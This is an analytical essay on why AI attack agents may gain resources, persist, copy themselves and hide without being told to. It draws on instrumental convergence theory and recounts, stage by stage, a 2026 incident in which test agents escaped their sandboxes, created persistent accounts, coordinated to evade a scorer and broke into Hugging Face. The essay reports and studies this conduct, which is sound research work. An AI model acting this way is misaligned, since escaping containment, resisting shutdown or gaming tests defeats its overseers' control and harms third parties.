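# Why AI attack agents may persist, copy themselves and evade detection without being told to

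## What attack agents are and what counts as going beyond the task

An attack agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) model running in software that lets it act on computers, with an offensive task such as breaking into a company's network. The person or organisation that gives it the task is its operator. Operators include criminals, as well as security firms and AI developers that test attack agents on practice systems to learn what they can do. In September 2026, Spain's data protection agency reported the country's first personal data breach by an attack agent. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the breach as a theft in several stages. *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) adds that the agent scanned the firm for weaknesses before it reached any files.

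An agent with a narrow task may do more than its operator asked, such as collecting passwords and computing power, securing a way back into the network, copying itself, or hiding. One possible explanation is that these steps help with almost any goal. Another is that they result from how developers train models. Both explanations are hard to assess without defining "agent" and "without being told to", a phrase that covers several different things.

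### Model, harness and instruction

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model cannot open a file or contact a server. Software around it, called the harness, supplies tools, memory and instructions, and turns the model's text into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, the harness carries out the action specified in the model's output, and the outcome returns to the model as new input. This loop lets an agent try another way into a system when one fails. A harness may also halt the loop at set points until a person approves the next action.

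The operator's instruction is text that enters this loop at the start, often along with other instructions. Whoever wrote the harness may have put standing instructions before it that the operator may never have read. The model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who has them can run it. Many agents cannot access their own weights because the harness exchanges text with a company's servers, where the weights stay.

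Models first learn from large amounts of text, including much of what people have written about hacking. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. For a hacking exercise, the reward can depend on something a program can check, such as whether the agent obtained a hidden file. Such a check covers only the result, so training can strengthen whatever steps came before a success, including unnecessary ones. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act.

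Reid and colleagues say an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that would pass for planning if they came from a person. They make no claim about understanding or intent. "Chooses" can be used in the same limited sense, to mean that when the agent acts, the model's output selects a step that neither the operator nor the harness specified.

### The stages of an intrusion

Security analysts commonly describe break-ins using ATT&CK, a catalogue that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Its top-level entries, called tactics, describe what an attacker is trying to achieve at a given point rather than how. For example, the security company Palo Alto Networks defines persistence as trying to maintain a foothold.

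Palo Alto Networks lists the stages in the following order. The attacker gathers information about the target, sets up resources for the operation, gets into the network and runs code there. The attacker then keeps a foothold, gains higher permissions and avoids detection. After that, the attacker collects credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access), explores the network and moves from machine to machine. Finally, the attacker gathers the data, keeps in contact with the controlled machines, sends the data out and, in some attacks, damages what remains. Real intrusions skip some stages and repeat others. MITRE also changes the list. The April edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) split the old heading for avoiding detection into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", and the October edition (2026) lists 15 tactics for company networks.

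### One file, and four things the agent might do besides

Suppose an operator tells an agent to steal one file, a contract, from a company's server. This is a limited goal because it is complete once the operator has the contract. The agent will have to get into the server, find the file and transfer it out. It could also behave in four further ways.

*Acquiring resources* means gaining credentials, money, computing power or access to other systems. An agent may need one password to carry out the theft, but it probably doesn't need a hundred more that it collects along the way.

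*Persistence* means access to a system that survives a restart, a lost connection or the end of a run. It is easy to confuse with perseverance, which means continuing to work after repeated failure. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, describes an agent that kept up an attack for two weeks after someone had bypassed its model's safeguards. The attack's duration is a sign of perseverance, but does not by itself show that the agent had gained lasting access to any system.

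*Replication* means making another working copy of the agent. The agent might copy its weights to another machine and run them there. It might instead start a second harness that calls the same model over the network. This is far easier, but the copy then depends on the company that serves the model.

*Evasion* means acting so that automated checks or people do not notice or stop the agent. Attacks can succeed with little evasion. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the tools used in that attack gave up stealth for speed and left easily noticed traces.

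Any of these may be part of the job. They become escalation when, in pursuit of the task, they go beyond what the operator asked for or what the task's rules allow. In *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives a looser criterion: agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that the original instructions do not explicitly outline. Taken literally, that covers nearly everything an agent does. Someone who asks an agent for a contract doesn't also list the folders to look in, yet searching them is plainly within the task. It is an instrumental step, something the agent does because it helps reach the goal. The same article describes a clearer case of escalation. A man told his AI assistant to book a gym class, and it booked classes weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow and pushed another person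 off a waiting list. He hadn't mentioned either step, but they count as escalation because they broke the booking rules and deprived someone else of a place.

### Four meanings of "without being told to"

Now suppose the agent creates a hidden account before it takes the contract, and the account would let it back into the network next month. There are four possible explanations for why it did this.

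1. **Ordered.** The operator asked for lasting access.
2. **Built in.** The author of the harness wrote the step into its code or standing instructions, whatever the operator may have asked.
3. **Customary.** Human attackers usually do this at this point, and the model learned from records of their attacks.
4. **Chosen.** The model's output selected the step because it helps to get the contract, for instance because the connection keeps dropping.

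An agent may persist, copy itself or evade detection out of custom or by choice, without being told to in either case. Only a chosen step is direct evidence for the view that goals themselves give agents reasons to do these things.

The boundaries between these categories can blur because an order can be vague enough to cover almost anything. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies while the agents did the work. Someone who asks an agent to get into a company and sets no limits has arguably ordered whatever that requires, even without knowing what it is, so little the agent does would go beyond the task.

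Steps built into an agent can look like its own initiative from outside. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that Symantec's researchers found an agent that hijacked AI models and was designed to run a whole attack without human intervention. If the design included the hijacking, the agent's makers were using it to acquire resources. Harnesses also shape behavior in less direct ways than written instructions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation by Yin and colleagues, across 750 tasks for embodied agents, in which the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. Those tasks are very different from hacking, but the finding is a reason not to attribute everything an agent does to the model.

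Imitation of human attackers is a serious alternative to choice as an explanation for why an agent keeps its access or hides, because both behaviours are so common in human attacks. Picus' *The Red Report 2026* (2026) analysed more than 1.1 million malicious files and found that eight of the ten most common techniques serve evasion or persistence. The 80% figure applies only to those ten, not to all known techniques, as the headline of Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) might suggest. In the same data, the encryption of victims' files, which is typical of ransomware, fell by 38%. A model that learned hacking from records like these would have seen many hidden accounts, and might create one on a job where it serves no purpose. Imitation explains replication less well, at least as a separate stage of an attack, because replication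 is not listed as its own category among the ATT&CK tactics.

Reinforcement learning blurs the line between custom and choice. A step that often preceded reward in training may become a habit with no human precedent and no reasoning behind it when the agent acts. We can tell the two apart by checking whether the agent takes the step only when it is useful. An agent that creates the hidden account only when the connection is unreliable is choosing, in the modest sense above, while one that creates it even when it already has the contract is acting from habit, wherever the habit came from.

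### Programs that spread as written

Ordinary malware, meaning harmful software, is the extreme case of built-in behavior. Its author decides in advance when it will copy itself and how it will hide, and the program follows those rules wherever it runs. An attack agent can make these decisions while it runs, based on what it finds. But an attack going further than its author intended doesn't by itself show that the software chose to do so, since fixed programs have done the same for decades.

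The best-documented case is the worm, or self-spreading program, that the graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, Morris had the fairly limited aim of demonstrating the weakness of security on computer networks. He wanted the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and escape notice, so he made it check whether a machine already had a copy and normally move on if the answer was yes. But an administrator could have protected a machine by making it falsely answer yes, so Morris programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer.

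Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would check each machine for an existing copy. Because it copied itself anyway one time in seven when it found one, seventy such checks produced ten surplus copies. Machines around the country crashed or froze. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late. Dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site. In present terms, Morris designed the worm to replicate and evade detection, but not to persist. He made it stop running when a computer shut down, and he had counted on those shutdowns to keep copies from piling up.

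NotPetya, a destructive program released in June 2017, did far more damage. Britain's Foreign Office attributed it to the Russian military and said its primary targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors. Its "indiscriminate design" caused it to spread to other European and Russian businesses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion. One of them, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost its most critical computer systems for about a week. The intentions of NotPetya's creators are less certain than those of Morris, whose aims a court examined. They may have foreseen the wider spread and not cared. Either way, the program spread by following rules that people had written, and it had no means of assessing whether infecting another hospital would serve their purpose.

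### What a log can show

The log entry for the hidden account gives a time, a machine and an account name. The entry would be the same whether the operator ordered the account, the harness required it, or the model created it by imitation or for a reason of its own. The victim of an attack usually has little other evidence. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports that after the July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face, the company could tell that an agent system had driven the whole attack. OpenAI needed still more time to realise that the agents were its own, according to Tuquero.

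The operator has better evidence, because they can check the instruction to see whether anyone ordered the account and the harness to see whether anyone built it in. To judge whether the model was following custom or making a choice, they can read its chain of thought, which Bengio and colleagues cautiously describe as something that can indicate how a model arrived at its answer. But the chain of thought is also model output, and a model trained on thousands of reports of intrusions can give the usual reason for a step as well as take the step.

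Researchers can test whether the agent makes the hidden account by choice or out of habit by rerunning the one-file task with one thing changed, such as using a different harness, providing a steady connection, or explicitly banning new accounts. Choice is the more likely explanation if the account appears only when it would help, and habit is more likely if it appears regardless.

Such experiments need to separate capability, what a model can do when asked, from propensity, what it tends to do unasked. An agent that never copies itself may lack the ability or the tendency. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests propensity by offering a model two simulated tools in each scenario. Both would complete the same task, but one is safe and the other is harmful and carries an explicit warning against its use. The safe tool then keeps returning errors, and the researchers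 add pressure such as a deadline or a shortage of resources. Neither tool takes special skill to use, so the model's choice reflects propensity. Giving the harmful tools innocuous names, while leaving their functions and warnings unchanged, raised the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini chose them from 15.8% to 59.3%.

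## Why a limited goal can give reasons to gain resources, stay and hide

A step that nobody ordered counts as chosen only if it would have helped the agent with its task. Treating a hidden account as a choice therefore requires knowing when such an account would help. The standard argument about this is called instrumental convergence. It was developed for imagined agents that play chess or make paperclips without end, mostly with far more than human intelligence. An attack agent sent to steal one contract has a job that ends, so only part of the argument applies to it.

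### The argument, premise by premise

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and guard their goals against change, unless their designers explicitly counteract these "drives". Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrated the idea with a chess robot whose only aim is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot cannot win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power and money would improve its chess, which gives it reasons to break into computers and rob banks, and its aim gives it no reason to avoid either. Copying is a form of self-protection. When many copies are running, the loss of any one matters less, and the copies are safer far apart because damage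 tends to strike one place at a time.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the claim more carefully. Some intermediate aims, including survival and resources, raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Applied to the stolen contract, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent has a final goal, here possession of the contract, and picks actions by how much they raise the chance of reaching it.
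2. Reaching the goal takes time, so the agent must keep running and keep its access for a while.
3. Certain things, such as spare passwords or a second way in, raise the chance of success.
4. The agent is capable enough to recognise this.
5. Neither the cost of getting these things nor anything else the agent cares about outweighs the gain.

If all five hold, the agent will take the extra steps whether or not anyone ordered them. None of the premises involves malice or a wish to live. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

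The second premise, from Bostrom's discussion of survival, is that an agent has a reason to be around later only if its goal extends some way into the future. He added that software able to copy itself exactly may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal continues. An attack agent could therefore make copies of itself instead of protecting the one already running.

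Short versions of the argument tend to leave out the fifth premise, but Bostrom included it. He allowed that agents without an easy way to acquire resources may not find it worth the effort, and that competition with equally capable agents complicates the argument. But his main case was a superintelligence without rivals, for which acquiring resources becomes steadily easier. An intruder in a company's network has people working against it, and acquiring resources does not become easier for it in the same way.

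### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced the vague phrase "a wide range of final goals" with a theorem. It uses Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice in which the world is in one of a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action that moves the world to another state, perhaps with some randomness, and each state carries a reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. An optimal policy collects the most total reward, with a reward *t* steps ahead weighted by γ^*t*. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. When it is near 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and when it is 0, only the next step counts.

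The authors define the power of a state *s* as the ability to achieve a range of goals from there:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here V\* is the most reward an agent could collect starting from *s*, and E averages over many possible ways of assigning rewards. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward of the starting state, because the agent cannot control where it starts. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

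In a simple example, every state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there gets the larger of two random rewards, which averages 2/3. Shutdown therefore gives an agent less power than a choice of two states does.

A symmetry argument extends the result from averages to "most goals". Suppose the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled. Swapping the labels turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger, but the reverse swap does not always work. So among the relabelled versions of any reward function, at least as many favour the action that leaves more options as favour the other. These models usually represent shutdown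 as a single state with no exit, and for most reward functions an optimal agent avoids it.

The proof concerns optimal policies, which no trained model follows exactly. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the same result, then extends the theory to learned policies in a later chapter. But *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), which draws on the theorem for support, notes that the theorem's lead author has warned against applying it to trained policies, because reward is not what they optimise. The result also depends on future rewards mattering. When γ is 0 and every state's reward comes from the same distribution, the two actions are equally likely to be best.

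What the counting shows is also open to question. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most reward functions would favour going there and never leaving. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are all much alike, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on relabelled versions of them. Relabelling the contract thief's rewards gives an agent that wants some other file, and that agent's preferences tell us little about the thief.

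Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the idea in a more general setting, with any ranking of final outcomes and any finite tree of choices. He concludes that power is a convergent goal, but that many pairs of options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent is after. For example, if two sets of passwords each open machines that the other does not, neither set gives more power in every respect. To predict which set the agent will take, an observer has to know which machine holds the contract. The prediction that agents will seek power becomes more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

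When an agent has a limited task, an observer often knows its goal. If the operator named a particular file, for example, the observer can ask whether a given step helps with that task, without having to consider what most goals would favour.

### When an extra step pays

Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. Without the extra step, the agent succeeds with probability *p*. With it, and provided nobody notices, the agent succeeds with probability *p′*. The step adds a risk *d* that defenders catch the agent and end the attempt, and it has a cost *c*, in the same units as success. The step pays if

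(1 − *d*)*p′* − *c* > *p*.

Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that an agent attempting an hour-long theft has a 0.90 chance of success without a foothold and 0.93 with one, and that creating the foothold adds a 5% risk of capture. Even if *c* is 0, the left side is 0.95 × 0.93, or about 0.88. This is less than 0.90, so the agent does better without the foothold. Creating one would be worthwhile only if it added a risk below about 3%.

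Now suppose that nobody will sign the contract for 21 days, and the agent must keep its access until then. Every day there is a 5% chance that it loses access, perhaps because someone restarts a machine or changes a password. A foothold cuts that to 1% a day. Without the foothold, the chance of lasting 21 days is 0.95^21, or 0.34. With it, the chance is 0.99^21, or 0.81, which falls to 0.77 after allowing for the 5% risk of capture. The job has changed only in length, and the operator still wants one file and nothing afterwards.

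| Length of task | Chance of success without a foothold | Chance with a foothold, after the added 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 2 days | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 7 days | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 21 days | 0.34 | 0.77 |

On these numbers, the foothold becomes worthwhile at two days. For the 21-day job, it would be worth creating unless it added a risk of capture above 58%. Even an agent with a modest goal can have strong reasons to create a foothold, because those reasons depend on how fragile its position is and for how long.

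The same inequality limits the number of passwords worth collecting. If each password has a 20% chance of failing when the agent needs it, one password gives an 80% chance of getting in, two give 96% and three give 99.2%. A fourth adds less than one percentage point. If every password after the first carries a 1% risk of detection, the agent does best to stop at three.

If checking had no downside, the agent would never have a reason to stop. Bostrom made this point in a footnote about an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to verify that there were 32 and that all met the specifications, and then verify again. Each check would gain less than the one before, but with no downside and nothing better to do, the agent would keep checking because it could always become more certain that it had succeeded. In an intrusion, however, each further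 check is activity on a network that somebody may be watching. Once the operator has confirmed receipt of the contract, even a small risk outweighs what another check could gain.

The result changes when the operator's rules leave no way of getting the contract, as can happen when a test is faulty. Then *p* is 0, and the step is worth taking if (1 − *d*)*p′* > *c*. A forbidden route with a 2% chance of working and a 90% risk of capture is worth 0.002, which is still more than zero. The model treats capture as no worse than failure, so an agent that is sure to fail within the rules loses nothing by trying. It would hold back only if breaking the rules carried a penalty of its own, as it would for an agent that cared about the rules, and if that penalty were large enough. A penalty of 0.01 rules out the 2% attempt but not a forbidden route that works 60% of the time and that nobody is likely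 to notice.

### Hiding and copying

Evading detection makes defenders less likely to end the attempt early. If working carefully lowers the daily risk of losing access from 5% to 2%, the chance of keeping access for a 21-day job rises from 0.34 to 0.65. But if working carefully also doubles the length of the job to 42 days, the chance falls to 0.43, and if it makes the job more than about two and a half times as long, the agent would do better to hurry. A fast, noisy attack, like the automated one that Google reported, can therefore be the better way to reach a limited goal.

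Once the agent has copied the contract out of the network, removing its traces doesn't help it obtain the contract. Removing them is still useful if the operator wants the theft to stay secret, or if the agent has another task in the same network. If the agent hides its tracks when neither is true, habit is a better explanation than the goal.

An agent can raise its chance of reaching a goal by copying itself. If one copy has a 0.5 chance of success and the copies succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. Real copies are rarely independent. They run the same model, may depend on the same stolen password, and could all stop at once if the company that serves the model closes an account. If such a shared failure has probability 0.3, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds falls to 0.7 × 0.875, or about 0.61. That is still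 well above the 0.35 chance for a single copy facing the same risk, but no number of copies can raise the chance above 0.70.

Extra copies also raise the risk of detection. If we ignore the shared failure and assume that each copy after the first adds a 10% risk of exposing the whole attempt, the chance of success is 0.68 with two copies, 0.71 with three and 0.68 with four. A goal involving one file therefore gives an agent reason to make a few copies at most, not to keep multiplying.

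### Deadlines and "good enough"

An urgent goal can remove the reasons for extra steps. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing technology would be irrational for this agent because it would only delay the delivery. In the model, this urgency corresponds to a high *c*.

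An agent may have reason to keep its access past a deadline if the deadline is part of the operator's plans but not of the agent's goal. If the goal is to have the contract by five o'clock, access at six is worthless and the agent has no reason to secure it. If the goal is just to have the contract, and the operator ends the run at five, a foothold could let a later run try again. Operators who think they have set the first kind of goal may have set the second. An agent that cared only about its next step, like the one with γ = 0 in the theorem, would have no reason to keep access for later, but it also could not carry out a theft, because nearly every step of a theft brings no reward in itself.

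Deadlines can also make resources more valuable. Suppose the contract is on one of 1,000 machines and an agent can search 50 an hour. With five hours left, it can search 250, which gives it a 25% chance of success. If it made three copies of itself, the four agents could search all 1,000. Even if each copy added a 5% risk of exposing the attempt, the chance of success would be 86%. Given 20 hours, the original agent could finish alone, and copies would only add risk. So a shorter deadline gives an agent less reason to persist but, past a certain point, more reason to copy itself and seize computing power.

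Another proposal is to build agents that satisfice, meaning they accept any plan whose chance of success reaches some threshold and do not look for a better one. With a threshold of 0.85, such an agent would accept the one-hour theft either without a foothold (a 0.90 chance of success) or with one (0.88). It has no reason to add the foothold or to leave it out, so it uses whichever acceptable plan it finds first. If the model has learned from many descriptions of human break-ins, that plan may well include a hidden account.

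In the 21-day task, only the plan with the foothold meets a threshold of 0.70, so the satisficer chooses it, as a maximiser would. If the rules make success impossible, any threshold above zero excludes every plan that obeys them. A small penalty for each step the agent wasn't ordered to take works better for the short theft, because it breaks the tie in favour of the plain plan. The penalty has little effect in the long task, where the foothold gains 0.43.

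### Useful to have and rational to pursue

The strongest objection to the general argument is to the word "implying" in Bostrom's statement of it, which infers what an agent is likely to pursue from what would help it. Gallow thinks this is a bad inference. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. The same distinction appears in the model, where *p′* > *p* means that a step would help and the full inequality means that taking it is rational. In the one-hour theft, the foothold meets the first condition but not the second.

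Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming that a very capable agent faces smaller drawbacks means assuming something about its desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open. That seems right for an agent we know nothing about. It is less of a problem for an agent known to be after a particular file, since many of the drawbacks it faces are simply reductions in its chance of getting the file. Better skills would make those reductions smaller, whatever else the agent might want.

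Gallow also tests the general claim by giving an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, desires picked at random. The selection favours no outcome over another, and how much she values one outcome is independent of how much she values the rest. In any single decision, she is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts. When there are more than two acts or several rounds of choice, she is more likely to prefer acts that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, or allow more choices later. He finds no bias toward survival or resources as such.

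A bias toward leaving choices for later is not the same as a bias toward survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same choice again. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if her desires are random, she will probably play roulette.

A natural reply to the random-desires argument is that convergence concerns the steps that many plans share rather than whole plans. If almost every good plan for almost every goal starts with getting a password, we can safely predict that an agent will try to get one, even though either of two complete plans is equally likely to be better. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow accepts part of this reply. Plans that seek power early have an advantage because there are more of them and a disadvantage because their results are less predictable,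 and he says he has no idea which effect is stronger in a given decision.

We can conclude little about attack agents from either side of this exchange, because the agents' goals are not random. An operator chose them, and training shaped how the model pursues them. The objection that an action's usefulness must be weighed against its drawbacks still applies, which is why we consider cases one at a time.

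### Agents with more than one goal

So far the agent has cared only about the contract. Thorstad objects that real agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He therefore distinguishes three claims: that some things would help agents reach a goal, that agents will pursue those things, and that agents will pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The third claim is much stronger than the other two, and he thinks the leading arguments do not establish it.

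He may well be right about that, but an agent that creates a hidden account need not go on to seek world domination. Escalation during a theft requires only the weaker claim about pursuit, which is much easier to believe when a step has a small gain and a small downside. The agent's other goals still matter because they determine *c*. Unlike an agent that seeks only the contract, one that gives weight to its operator's limits, or to the interests of the company it has broken into, loses something by taking a step it wasn't told to take.

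Thorstad is fairly optimistic that language models will have such goals. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model can state the right considerations, but not that it would act on them several hundred steps into a difficult task. His optimism is also harder to apply to attack agents, because their operators have often removed or bypassed whatever would make a model consider its victims, as in the attack on the European telecom company.

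Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, applies the same reasoning to agents that resist being switched off. Even if survival helps an agent achieve one goal, it may not help with the agent's goals as a whole, which could include respecting what people want. To tell whether it does, we would need to know what all the goals are and how much each one matters to the agent.

The same paper examines a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that looks more threatening. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions about the agent's preferences and planning, it will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get when the button stays unpressed. Five of the assumptions are fairly standard. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what results, not about whether it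 interfered with the button. Such an agent does not count breaking the rules as a drawback in itself, so the theorem is most informative about agents of this kind.

Thorstad illustrates the alternative with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told. The dog's preference can depend on whether Thorstad has given the command. An agent with preferences like this could work hard at a theft and still stop when told. Arguments about rational agents cannot settle whether training reliably produces such preferences.

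### Any task that takes time

Clark answers the critics without surveying possible goals. If a goal takes time and the agent has to keep running to reach it, a shutdown before the end makes success less likely. This follows from what the goal requires, so Gallow's finding of no bias toward survival among random desires doesn't affect the argument. The agent's expected achievement is what it would achieve if nobody ever intervened, minus the expected loss from interventions. Other things equal, the more readily people intervene, the greater that loss.

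Clark also requires the goal to stay the same until the agent reaches it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the related claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals, arguing that giving up a goal is not in itself a failure to take the means to it. This dispute matters more for an agent whose project lasts many years than for one whose goal ends with the job.

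An agent that expects people to correct its mistakes, however, has a reason to welcome intervention, because corrections make it more likely to succeed. Clark therefore limits the argument to agents that see no corrective value in oversight. An attack agent's operator may help it by interrupting when it searches the wrong server, but the company's security staff will not be trying to help it find the contract. So the agent has a much stronger reason to evade defenders than to evade its operator, and the operator has often ordered it to evade defenders.

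Clark concedes that the argument shows the direction of the incentive but not its size, so it doesn't predict what an agent will do. The incentive can be tiny. If there is a 2% chance that the operator halts the one-hour theft for reasons unrelated to the task, the agent's chance of success falls from 0.90 to 0.882. Resisting the halt can recover at most that 0.018, and any resistance that adds over 2% to the risk of failure does more harm than good. If the theft took 21 days, with a 2% chance of a halt each day, halts would end about 35% of attempts, and resistance would be worth considerably more.

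The argument does not apply to tasks that can finish without the agent, because shutdown need not be a loss for them. For example, an agent that expected to be stopped before anyone signed the contract could leave a small program on the company's server to send the file out when it appeared. The agent would then have no reason to resist its operator, but it would have left lasting access in the victim's network to get a single file.

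## The Hugging Face intrusion, step by step

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had set to solve a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to pass the test. The case resembles a limited criminal task, such as stealing the contract, because each agent's goal had a clear end point, which was to submit one short piece of text and receive a passing score. It differs from one because OpenAI was measuring what its models could do and wanted nothing from Hugging Face. OpenAI had also turned off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with serious cyberattacks.

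Most of the evidence comes from two reports dated 26 August 2026. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines the agents' messages and reasoning, mostly from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

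### A blocked task and a shared package store

Each task in the test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a target program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of text that proves it succeeded. The instructions ruled out every other route and warned that an agent taking one would fail. The test's makers had unintentionally included some tasks in which the weakness gave no way to reach the flag.

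OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet and away from other agents. But the agents could all fetch software packages from the same internal store, a product called Artifactory, and see traces of one another's activity there. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had trained the research model to persevere, which the company calls persistence, and to work with other agents.

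Agents had been misusing the store since the spring. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents began finding these notes and adding their own. By 26 May, agents had used the store to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team had noticed the notes and the forbidden connections.

By 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym had obtained administrator rights over the package store. That day, one of them created a user account that would outlast its run, much like the hidden account in the contract example. OpenAI describes one such account in its narrative but lists two in its timeline, created nine minutes apart. Agents also installed add-ons that let them run commands on the store. Monitoring software raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced the activity to the test, but on-call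 staff advised that the test did not have to stop. Responders found the unauthorised account only after the agents' heavy traffic had knocked out the store on 4 July. OpenAI then rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

It is unclear why the agent made the account. It already had a working administrator credential, so the account would have helped mainly if that credential stopped working or if other agents needed a way in. Or the model may have copied the habit from human intruders. Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning of the agent that first obtained administrator rights. But OpenAI says a different agent created the account, and the company has not published that agent's reasoning.

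### From a request for ideas to 41 servers

Late on 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program discarded the output of the weakness the agent had to use. It had noticed that other agents could read text it left in the rebuilt store, so it posted a request for ideas there. Within three hours, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through this message board.

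Within hours, agents on the board worked out how to calculate the flag for any task from public information. They could have submitted it and passed, but they inferred from a paper on ExploitGym that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. They called an agent "poisoned" once it had seen its calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to find that moment in its records and disqualify it. The agents went on to attack another company largely to get past this check, though OpenAI was not running one.

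They had already regained internet access through the store. On 9 July they took control of a testing environment that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company, without breaching Modal's own systems. The environment gave them freer and more convenient internet access, and they later used it as a base for the attack.

The same morning, PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted Hugging Face dataset containing records of another AI model's attempts at a similar test, and asked the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face user credentials exposed online and posted them. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

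Early on 11 July, 38148c obtained internal information from a Hugging Face server, including credentials for the company's live systems. Hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. That afternoon, agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server for the first time, and later that day they installed a program that let them keep sending instructions and collecting the results. By the early hours of 12 July, they had administrator-level access to one cluster, or group of connected machines, and could start their own programs in others. OpenAI says they went from controlling part of a single server to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They eventually ran code on 41 servers.

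About 700 agents took part in the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that they took some 17,600 actions and that most of these actions failed, according to Hugging Face. A failed attempt did little to hinder the group, because hundreds of agents were trying different routes and posting what they learned. The agents obtained four private code repositories, some private datasets and many more credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

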